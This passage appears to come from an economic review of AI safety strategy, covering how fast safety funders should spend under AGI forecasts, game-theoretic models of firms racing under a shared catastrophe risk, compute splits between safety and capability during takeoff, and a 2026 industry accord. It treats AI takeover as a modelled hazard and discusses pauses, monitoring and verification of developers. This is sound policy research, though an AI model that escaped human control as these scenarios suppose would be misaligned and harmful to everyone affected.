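*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a slower forecast from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If this means an even chance by the end of 2030, the hazard is about 17 percent a year. Both forecasts are for AI more capable than AGI, so the AGI hazard should be somewhat higher.

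The table shows what share of its remaining budget a fund should spend each year under the leftover-value rule, with a 2 percent discount rate. As before, once AGI arrives, the fund has one last year to spend the rest. The columns differ in how much that year matters.

| Forecast | Hazard per year | Last year worth nothing | Worth one ordinary year | Worth ten ordinary years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
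| Round figure from the first section | 10% | 12% | 11% | 6% |
| Patel, even chance by the end of 2030 | 17% | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| AI Futures Project, 35 percent before 2028 | 38% | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| AI Futures Project, 65 percent before 2028 | 92% | 94% | 49% | 9% |

These are continuous rates, so at 94 percent a year, a fund that earns no interest would spend 61 percent of its money in the first year.

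A fund that expects its leftover money to be useless should react strongly to the new forecasts, while one that expects the last year before AGI to be worth ten ordinary years should hardly react. If that last year is worth fifty ordinary ones, the best rate is 2 percent in every row. A nearer date makes each ordinary year less likely to happen, but it also brings the valuable last year closer, and the two effects cancel. Before it argues about AGI dates, a fund should therefore find out what it could buy in the last months.

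#### What happens if 2027 passes

The table assumes that the hazard never changes, and this assumption can strongly affect the result. If money left unspent when AGI arrives is worthless, the best share of the fund to spend in a given year is one divided by the average wait for AGI, with later years discounted. Two forecasters can agree on an even chance of AGI before 2028 and still expect very different average waits, so their best shares can differ too.

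With a constant hazard, that even chance implies spending at 63 percent a year. If the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, because AI has to automate research before it can beat experts at everything, the average wait is shorter and the rate is 84 percent. But if a forecaster would conclude from a 2027 without AGI that current methods had stalled, and would then lower the hazard to 10 percent a year, the best rate today is only 20 percent, because this forecaster sees a large chance that the fund will need money through a long wait. A funder should therefore ask forecasters for a median date and for what they would believe in January 2028 if AGI had not arrived. The November forecast that AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a funder who expects one should use a lower hazard.

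#### What a better forecast is worth

Cook later used the 2022 model to measure the value of better forecasts, comparing one with a median AGI date of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who was certain of the wrong forecast, and then switched to the best plan for the right one, raised the chance of success by 20 or 35 percent, depending on which forecast was wrong. In the second model, which covers people and skills instead of money, the gains were 18 and 45 percent. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in either forecast changed the best plan very little, so small changes of opinion help a funder who is already unsure much less than better forecasts help people who are confident and mistaken.

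Forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter dates. At that time, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029, which implies a hazard of about 29 percent a year. By November the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, which implies a hazard of at least 61 percent a year. If money left unspent when AGI arrives is worthless, the best spending rate doubled in those three months.

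A fund can't hire and dismiss researchers at that speed, and the next update could go the other way. But when Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. This is a reason to give some weight to the higher hazards and not to treat the longest forecast as the cautious one.

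#### What faster spending can buy

With Cook's guess about diminishing returns, a fund that raises its annual spending from 4 to 40 percent of its capital gets only about twice as much research a year, and 1.6 times as much influence before allowing for what it already has. The real gain could be smaller. Cook and Corlouer noted that funders in 2022 seemed short of good projects and of people to assess them, and some readers of the model doubted that much higher spending would help at all. One suggested that funders might already be paying for every worthwhile project, in which case finding new projects would matter more than the spending rate.

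Short forecasts also weaken Ord's case for recruiting and training first. If a training programme takes two years to produce a useful researcher, the chance that AGI has not arrived by then is 71 percent at a hazard of 17 percent a year, and 30 percent at a hazard of 61 percent. An hour spent on training must therefore produce about 1.4 hours of later research in the first case, and 3.4 in the second, to match an hour of direct work. Ord's figure of a hundred hours gained for each hour spent came from a movement that had decades to grow.

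## AI firms racing under a shared risk of disaster

In Cook and Corlouer's model, the fund cannot affect when AGI arrives. In practice, that date depends on a race between AI developers. Most of the models below add a second hazard to the patent race, the yearly chance of a disaster that hits every firm at once.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of this problem. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

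A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and n teams all choose the safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. In return, its AI is riskier by ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain equals the cost when

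s = µ/(e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s. The table shows it for µ = 1, along with two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

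Information about capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take more risk. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level can't exceed its lead over the second team divided by e, so a narrow lead means a dangerous AI. At any higher safety level, the second team would gain by taking more risk and overtaking it.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can also make it safer. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

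Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time. Their model can't show how long safety researchers have to do their work, because it doesn't include time and each team makes a single choice.

### How many developers is too many?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models when AGI arrives. Firms divide their resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

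For example, suppose the chance that a firm's AGI causes doom equals the share of its resources that the firm spends on speed. The firm's chance of being first is proportional to that spending. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner, and every firm loses 1 if any firm causes doom.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, which is also the chance of doom | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
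| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With five firms, each firm expects the race to harm it, but leaving would be worse, because the other four would still bring a 27 percent chance of doom and the firm that left would give up its chance at the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to harm them. An article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions to build it.

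In the example, going from two firms to five also raises total speed by 43 percent. If AGI's hazard rate is 10 percent a year with two firms, it is 14.3 percent with five. Outside safety research that succeeds at a rate of 5 percent a year has a 26 percent chance of finishing before AGI with five firms, down from 33 percent with two.

The market's size also determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size it also makes AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. UChicago Harris reports that a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, and that a cautious public AI project might have the same effect.

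*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Its players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but each further competitor makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In these models, a single developer is safer than two, but whether five are worse than two depends on how the danger arises. A government that wants to slow AI by merging companies should therefore expect much less from reducing five firms to four than from reducing two to one.

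### Does a bigger danger slow anyone down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that two competing firms both lose everything they own, whichever launches first. Each firm then faces the same risk whether it launches first or lets its rival do so. The two choices differ only in the prize, so doubling the loss doesn't change either firm's decision.

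A greater risk may even reduce spending on safety. The paper cites Growiec and Prettner's finding that people who face a higher existential risk become more impatient and invest less in reducing it. Here again, the hazard acts as a higher discount rate.

The cancellation depends on the rival launching regardless of what the first firm does. If holding back leads the rival to hold back too, the first firm's choice changes the danger it faces, and the size of the loss matters.

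### When two rivals will stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when rival firms hold back. Each of two firms improves its technology at a steady speed until it chooses to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Until both have stopped, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The hazard rate of this disaster, λ, depends on the more advanced firm's technology.

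When a firm's rival has already stopped, developing for a short time dt longer raises all the firm's later profits by a proportion a × dt but carries a probability λ × dt of losing them all. The firm should therefore continue as long as a is greater than λ.

In one of their illustrations, firms compete for customers. If the model's unit of time is taken to be a year, each year of development raises a firm's profit by 30 percent at constant market share, and a firm that is a year ahead gets 73 percent of the customers. For two level firms, a is then 80 percent a year. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year (both continuous rates), so it reaches 80 percent a year after 3.5 years.

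If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point in any equilibrium. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too, since the rival would gain nothing by going on alone, so stopping is better than continuing to race. The firms may stop earlier, but at least one goes as far as a firm with no serious competitor would.

By the time the firms reach the limit, there is a 78 percent chance that the disaster has already happened. Two firms that chose a stopping date together would ignore the customers they expected to take from each other. They would stop when the hazard reached 30 percent, which happens after one year, when the chance is 22 percent. Both dates are calculated with lost profits as the only cost of disaster, so a planner who also counted the lives at stake would stop sooner.

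#### Slow news

The limit can disappear if news travels slowly. A firm that stops then has to watch its rival pull ahead, while the danger continues, until the rival finds out. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard is constant at 100 percent a year. Measured in years of current profit, the firm's position is worth

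- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race forever,
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never finds out.

If the rival finds out after a year on average, stopping first is worth 4.7, so a firm would rather stop than race forever. In this example, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to find out.

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the hazard is 55 percent a year, the rival's progress lowers profit by only 10 percent, and the firms discount at 50 percent, then racing forever is an equilibrium whenever news takes more than about seven months to arrive.

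Each firm wants to be the second to stop, so both may go past the limit while waiting for the other. Faster detection reduces this overshoot. Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

#### Distrust

A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop. In the first example above, suppose news takes two years on average. If each firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, it is worth stopping first if the rival seems likely to hold out. If both firms are willing to stop, but each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is, the chance that they race forever is at most 4.4 percent.

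Such low trust is enough only because a race in that example would almost certainly end in disaster within a few years. With the other set of numbers, trust has to be above 65 percent even if news takes only a month to arrive.

Better monitoring can make distrustful firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm in the first example puts the chance that its rival will stop at 8.3 percent. If news of a rival's actions takes longer than 2.3 years to arrive, the firms may still stop together on an agreed date, because waiting to check on the rival is dangerous. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, waiting is safe enough that the agreement breaks down, but the news is still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile, so the firms race. If it takes less than 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A treaty that improves monitoring from very poor to mediocre could therefore do harm.

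#### Danger that remains after stopping

In the July 2026 draft of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh also considered a danger that continues after development stops, as it would if a finished AI system could still cause a disaster. A firm then faces the existing hazard whether it stops or not, and the cost of going on is only the increase. It stops when

a ≤ λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. A severe but steady danger doesn't restrain the firms at all. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the race longer, because firms that expect to lose everything soon have less to protect. In the example with customers, the right side can never go above 40 percent, and a is 80 percent for firms that are level, so this rule gives no upper limit to the race.

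### Keeping pace with safety research

Firms in *Racing to Ruin* can't restart once they have stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race) and change it at any time. It also adds safety research, which advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the level that safety research has reached. Once either firm is above that level, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur with hazard rate λ, and pausing doesn't remove the hazard until safety research has caught up.

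If both firms pace, meaning that they advance at speed g along the safety level, there is no danger. Let a be the proportional rise in a firm's profit from a year of its own full-speed progress, and b the fall from a year of its rival's. Profits then grow at g(a − b), and a firm with a discount rate of r values its position, in years of current profit, at

1/(r − g(a − b))

If both race, profits grow at a − b, but the hazard works like a higher discount rate, and the position is worth

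1/(r + λ − (a − b))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

If the hazard is below this threshold, the firms can't sustain pacing, because either one can get at least the racing value by racing, whatever its rival does. If the danger grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety, λ is the effective hazard, meaning the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the growing hazard does.

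When the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. A firm with a small lead does better by slowing to speed g until its rival catches up, even if the rival never slows down. It gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a but avoids the larger hazard during that time.

The next table uses a = 60 percent, b = 40 percent and a discount rate of 25 percent a year. The risk of disaster is a constant 12 percent a year whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

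| Speed of safety research, as a share of full capability speed | Pacing can last if the hazard is at least | Racing can last if the hazard is at most | Outcome at a hazard of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 45% | racing |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | either |
| 75% | 5% | 15% | either |
| 90% | 2% | 6% | pacing |

Faster safety research favours pacing because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed. If the danger grows with the distance from safety, it also makes racing less dangerous, which favours racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that the first effect is stronger, but that if the danger rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities.

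#### Where both outcomes are possible

If either outcome is possible, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In the 50 percent row, a firm that is three months ahead, with its capabilities exactly at the safety level, has a position worth 5.9 years of current profit if it races. If it slows to let its rival catch up, its position is worth 6.1 years if both then pace, but 5.4 if the rival races on and the firm rejoins the race without its lead. It should slow down only if it is at least 74 percent sure that its rival will pace too.

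Once pacing has started, the threat of a permanent race can sustain it. Each firm paces as long as the other has, and races forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if racing is a believable threat, permanent pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to a permanent race.

Pacing also has to start before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. In the 50 percent row, two evenly matched firms that are already above the safety level will pause only if safety research can catch up within about seven months. If it needs longer, they prefer to race, because by pausing they would give up growth and still be exposed to the danger.

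#### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how capable a company's best system is. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. They assume that profits, danger and public knowledge all depend on the deployed models. A firm that breaks an agreement on the pace of development can therefore race in secret for the length of the delay, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

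In the example, pacing survives only delays of eight months or less when safety research runs at half speed, but it survives delays of more than nine years at three quarters of full speed. Any delay also makes it possible for both firms to race forever, no matter how high the hazard is. Firms may therefore gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR see their internal systems and report on their progress.

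This seems to conflict with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that more information makes a race more dangerous. But teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so they can only use information to decide when to take more risk. Firms that can respond to each other need information to make their threats and promises believable.

### Pacing in practice

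The chief executives of AI companies have described a situation much like the one in these models. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September, Amodei publicly called on developers to pace frontier development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics warned that government involvement could mainly protect the established companies.

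Judging by the models, a firm that paused alone would gain little time. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm is, so a pause by the leader delays the danger only until a rival overtakes that firm, and a pause by a follower doesn't delay it.

If one company's pause delayed AGI by a week, outside safety research with a 5 percent chance of success each year would be at most about 0.1 percentage points more likely to produce a result in time.

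A pause could matter more if it changed what other developers expect. A short pause sets a company back much less than a permanent stop, so it could be a reasonable way to test whether rivals will follow. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to respond to a safe move with one of their own, although they had much less at stake. But rivals can see an announcement more easily than they can check that a training run has not started, so without outside inspection, an announcement is weak evidence that a company has paused.

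### Safety research helps to set its own deadline

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the arrival date of AGI depends on whether the firms race or pace. Suppose AGI is five years away at full speed and both firms are now exactly at the safety level. If they pace and safety research moves at half that speed, AGI arrives in ten years. A forecast based on the recent speed of AI progress assumes, in effect, that the race will continue.

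Under pacing, faster safety research brings AGI forward because the firms can move faster without danger. At three quarters of full speed, AGI arrives in 6.7 years. People who want the benefits of AI soon therefore have a reason to fund safety work. In the patent race models, by contrast, safety research has no effect on the other side's speed.

Extra safety research is most valuable when it makes pacing possible. In the table, raising safety research from a quarter to half of full speed turns a certain race into one that the firms could avoid. The same increase could have almost no effect in other cases, for example when the hazard is so low that firms will race anyway. The formula s/(s + h) from the first section does not capture this jump because it gives a smooth return to effort.

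The timing of safety work also matters. If the firms start racing from the safety level while safety research moves at half speed, each year of racing leaves a gap that safety research would need a year to close. After about seven months, the firms in the example no longer find it worthwhile to pause. If safety research moves at three quarters of full speed, that point comes after 6.7 years. Safety work done before the gap opens therefore keeps a pause available, since later work may come after both firms have lost interest in pausing. Work on verifying what developers are training helps in a different way, by shortening the time in which a firm could cheat.

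These numbers come from examples, and nobody has measured a, b or the disaster hazard for real AI companies. The pacing model also has only two firms, and they agree on where the safety level is and how dangerous it is to pass it. Real developers disagree about both, and if Polborn's result applies to them, the least cautious one will set the pace. For a funder, the most important assumption is that g is fixed. A developer can raise g by moving its own researchers and computing power from capabilities to safety, which also slows the race.

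## Dividing a laboratory's compute between safety and capability

A developer that wants faster safety research has to take computing power, or compute, from another use. In October and November 2026, the economist Li Gan published four papers on how much to take, from which use, and when. They combine the patent race, the growth of knowledge and the risk of catastrophe in one model of the takeoff period. The date of the discovery depends only on how much compute goes into research, whereas in the patent races it was random. The model's uncertainty is about whether a catastrophe happens first and how well safety research works.

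### The model and its inputs

A laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At what Gan calls full speed, the laboratory gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

Capability rises with the square root of the compute used for capability research. Better AI also speeds up research, so the same compute achieves ten times as much at the end of the takeoff period as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

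Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard rate of a catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability and Ḟ is the speed at which it rises. The term h(F) is state risk per month, and k(F) is transition risk per unit of progress. Safety knowledge scales down both, and adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every later system. As in the growth models, slower development lengthens exposure to state risk, but here it also gives S more time to grow.

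At full speed, S grows by 0.086 a month. Half of that growth needs no dedicated compute, because a laboratory learns from the systems it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Moving all compute into safety raises that share twentyfold but makes S grow only 2.7 times as fast.

The main inputs are scenario judgments rather than estimates. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gave them in August 2026 "for the sake of example". In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Capping each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, lowers that chance to about 40 percent. The example also has China catching up in about a year if American companies stopped.

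Gan assumes that the 40 percent figure describes a 12-month pause at the start, which determines how productive safety research is in the model. If the same pause left a 60 percent risk, safety research would be less than half as productive. Nobody has measured how much risk such a pause would leave.

### A cap on risk and a deadline

Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard from the three leading companies combined will never exceed 0.049 a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The second promise protects the lead over a rival country.

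Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state risk would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the cap. Getting it under the cap takes 5.8 halvings of the risk. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the cap would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so the regulator can keep its promises on both the cap and the deadline only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as in the scenario.

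A regulator could instead fix the division of compute, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The dates are then predictable, but the risk depends on how well safety research works. If it doesn't work at all, such a rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. Under a cap on hazard, uncertainty about safety research affects the length of the delay. If the research is half as productive as in the scenario, staying under the cap requires 25 months of delay, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months.

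### Learn first, then replay

The minimum of 0.57 is too generous, because it leaves no compute for building AI. Gan therefore proposes a schedule called learn-then-replay. The laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months. Its compute quadruples in that time, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the original. The laboratory can use that eighth to retrace the full-speed path exactly, one year late, while the other seven eighths stay in safety research.

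This schedule meets both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as in the scenario. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that level and 2 percent at the scenario's productivity. Gan leaves open whether any schedule works between 0.57 and 0.69. The cap does little to produce these low risks, since a laboratory that stayed exactly at the cap for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

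Customers get no service for 30 months. This loses only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because AI quality and compute grow so fast that the first two years of full-speed service are worth just 7 percent of the five-year total. The model assumes that compute keeps doubling, but a company with no customers for two and a half years might not be able to pay for that growth.

The schedule is much cheaper if the regulator knows more about safety research.

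| Schedule | Lowest safety productivity, relative to the scenario | Loss of five-year services | Chance of catastrophe at the scenario's productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5 percent to safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| Cheapest schedule if productivity is at least 1 | 1 | 4.1% | 8% |

In the second row, the laboratory exceeds the cap at the scenario's productivity. In the third, it learns for only 7.5 months and then gives 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. With evidence that safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, the laboratory would give up about two thirds less to keep both promises.

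#### Why learning comes first

Bostrom's launch calculations put the pause at the end, when researchers can study the finished system. Gan puts it at the start because knowledge gained then protects every later system, and because waiting is safest while AI is still weak. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start that moves compute from capability research to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Near the end of a full-speed takeoff, the current system is so dangerous that waiting a month adds more risk than the learning in that month removes.

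In Gan's model, the best time to start the pause depends on the assumptions about safety research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the best time is still immediately. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time is month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no gain. If both are true, the best time is month 9.2, which leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. Bostrom assumes a much larger jump in productivity once AGI exists, which explains most of the disagreement.

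If the pause comes too late, the hazard may also exceed the cap. At full speed this happens in month 13.1, and no later research can undo it.

Gan's laboratory starts the takeoff period with no safety knowledge. If earlier work had already produced as much as eight months of research at the usual share, every hazard would be half as large, and the full-speed risk would be 50 percent instead of 75. The lowest productivity at which both promises are possible would fall from 0.57 to about 0.47. Outside funders can pay for this work before the takeoff period begins, provided its results still apply to later systems.

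#### A rival country during the pause

The 12 months of learning use up the whole lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, the rival has fewer of these ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It would have caught up by the time the replay began.

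If both countries agree to pause, this problem goes away, but the growth in compute that makes the replay easier also weakens the agreement. The longer the pause lasts, the more compute a country has if it secretly resumes research, and the sooner it reaches the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the time this takes falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

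### Whose compute, and when

Most laboratories won't stop serving customers for 30 months. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a smaller loss. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise get during an 18-month takeoff, which is less than 0.4 percent of the value of services over five years.

If customers give up a constant share of compute, safety research can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent of compute, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If they give up more at the start and less later, for the same total loss, the chance falls to 51 percent. On the best schedule Gan found, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 percent by about month 15. Capability research keeps half the compute throughout, so no capability is delayed. If the full-speed risk is 25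 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

The early start pays for two reasons. Knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come, and compute taken from customers early costs them less, since there is less of it and the AI is worse. On the best path, the last unit of compute is worth as much in safety research as it is to customers. Both uses have square-root returns, so where neither is at a limit, the ratio of safety's share s to customers' share i is proportional to

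[A × σ/(e^(0.055t) × √q)]²

Here A is the remaining hazard, σ is the productivity of safety research, q is the quality of the AI that customers use, and t is time in months. The number 0.055 combines the growth of compute with a small discount for later services. Over time, A falls and the denominator rises, so if σ is constant, the ratio falls by at least 10 percent a month. To reverse this, safety research would have to become more than three times as productive during the takeoff.

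Growth models, in which societies shift effort towards safety as they get richer, lead to the opposite recommendation. They assume that people value extra consumption less as they get richer, while the regulator in Gan's model values a unit of customer services equally at every date. The danger in Gan's model also ends with the takeoff period, so knowledge gained late can prevent little harm.

The last difference is the assumption that safety learning depends on the share of compute it gets, not the amount. Five percent of a laboratory's compute then produces as much learning in the first month as in the twelfth, when that share contains almost four times as many chips. This is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend, since more chips allow more experiments. If the part of learning that needs compute grew with the square root of total compute, compute growth would no longer favour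 early safety work, though the other reasons for doing it early would remain.

#### Customers or capability research

Safety compute could also come from capability research, which would slow development. Knowledge would have more time to build up, but customers would wait longer for better AI and for the compute released when capability research ends. If customers can use all the released compute, they lose a lot by waiting and would lose less by giving up compute now. If they can't use it, some of the safety compute should come from capability research. With the small sacrifice above, allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by at most 0.9 percentage points more than taking compute only from customers.

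The answer changes if capability research has more than 64 percent of compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan cites the accounts in Anthropic's registration statement, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so it doesn't prove that capability research exceeds 64 percent, but it suggests that Anthropic could cut capability research with less delay than the main scenario implies.

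### Three laboratories in a race

So far a regulator has chosen the schedule, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* three laboratories each choose a fixed share of compute for capability research, while safety's share stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Otherwise, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5.

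The laboratories race through the takeoff period in 18 months. If one rule set the same research share for all of them, chosen to maximise their joint value, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 75 percent.

In a race among three laboratories, a laboratory gains about 2.75 percent of its expected value by arriving a month earlier. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. If it slows down alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove by slowing together, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would cut the accumulated hazard by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, all three slow together and their odds of winning don't change, so a cut of 0.25 points is enough to justify the delay.

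| | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay, percentage points | Share of compute in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each laboratory counts the harm to all three | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

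The contest's share of the gap between the race and the common rule depends on whether Gan removes the contest first or second. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory already counts the harm to all three, the risk is 33 percent, and removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The contest and the ignored harm multiply each other, because ignoring two thirds of the harm triples the weight of every private gain from speed, including the prize. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the contest's share is 69 percent when Gan removes it first, 20 percent when he removes it second, and 44 percent on average.

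These shares don't measure how strongly real laboratories care about the prize, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the race produces a research share of 50 percent. The calculation shows that discounting and shared danger alone can't explain such a high share if the laboratories know that the risk is 75 percent. Laboratories that believed the risk was much smaller could race just as hard even if the contest were weak.

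The common rule maximises the value of the three companies, so it leaves out the lives that a catastrophe would end and the benefits that customers would lose by waiting. A 69-month takeoff would also be more than four years late, and a regulator worried about a rival country would not accept that. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the best common share would be 7.7 percent and the risk 47 percent.

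A single laboratory can reduce the risk much less. If only one adopted the common rule's share, the others would cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. With two laboratories instead of three, the race would take 28 months and carry a 53 percent risk. Four or five laboratories would put all the compute not reserved for safety into capability research, and the risk would be 81 percent.

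### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, which has no penalties, each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent auditor and a committee of independent board members then review the results.

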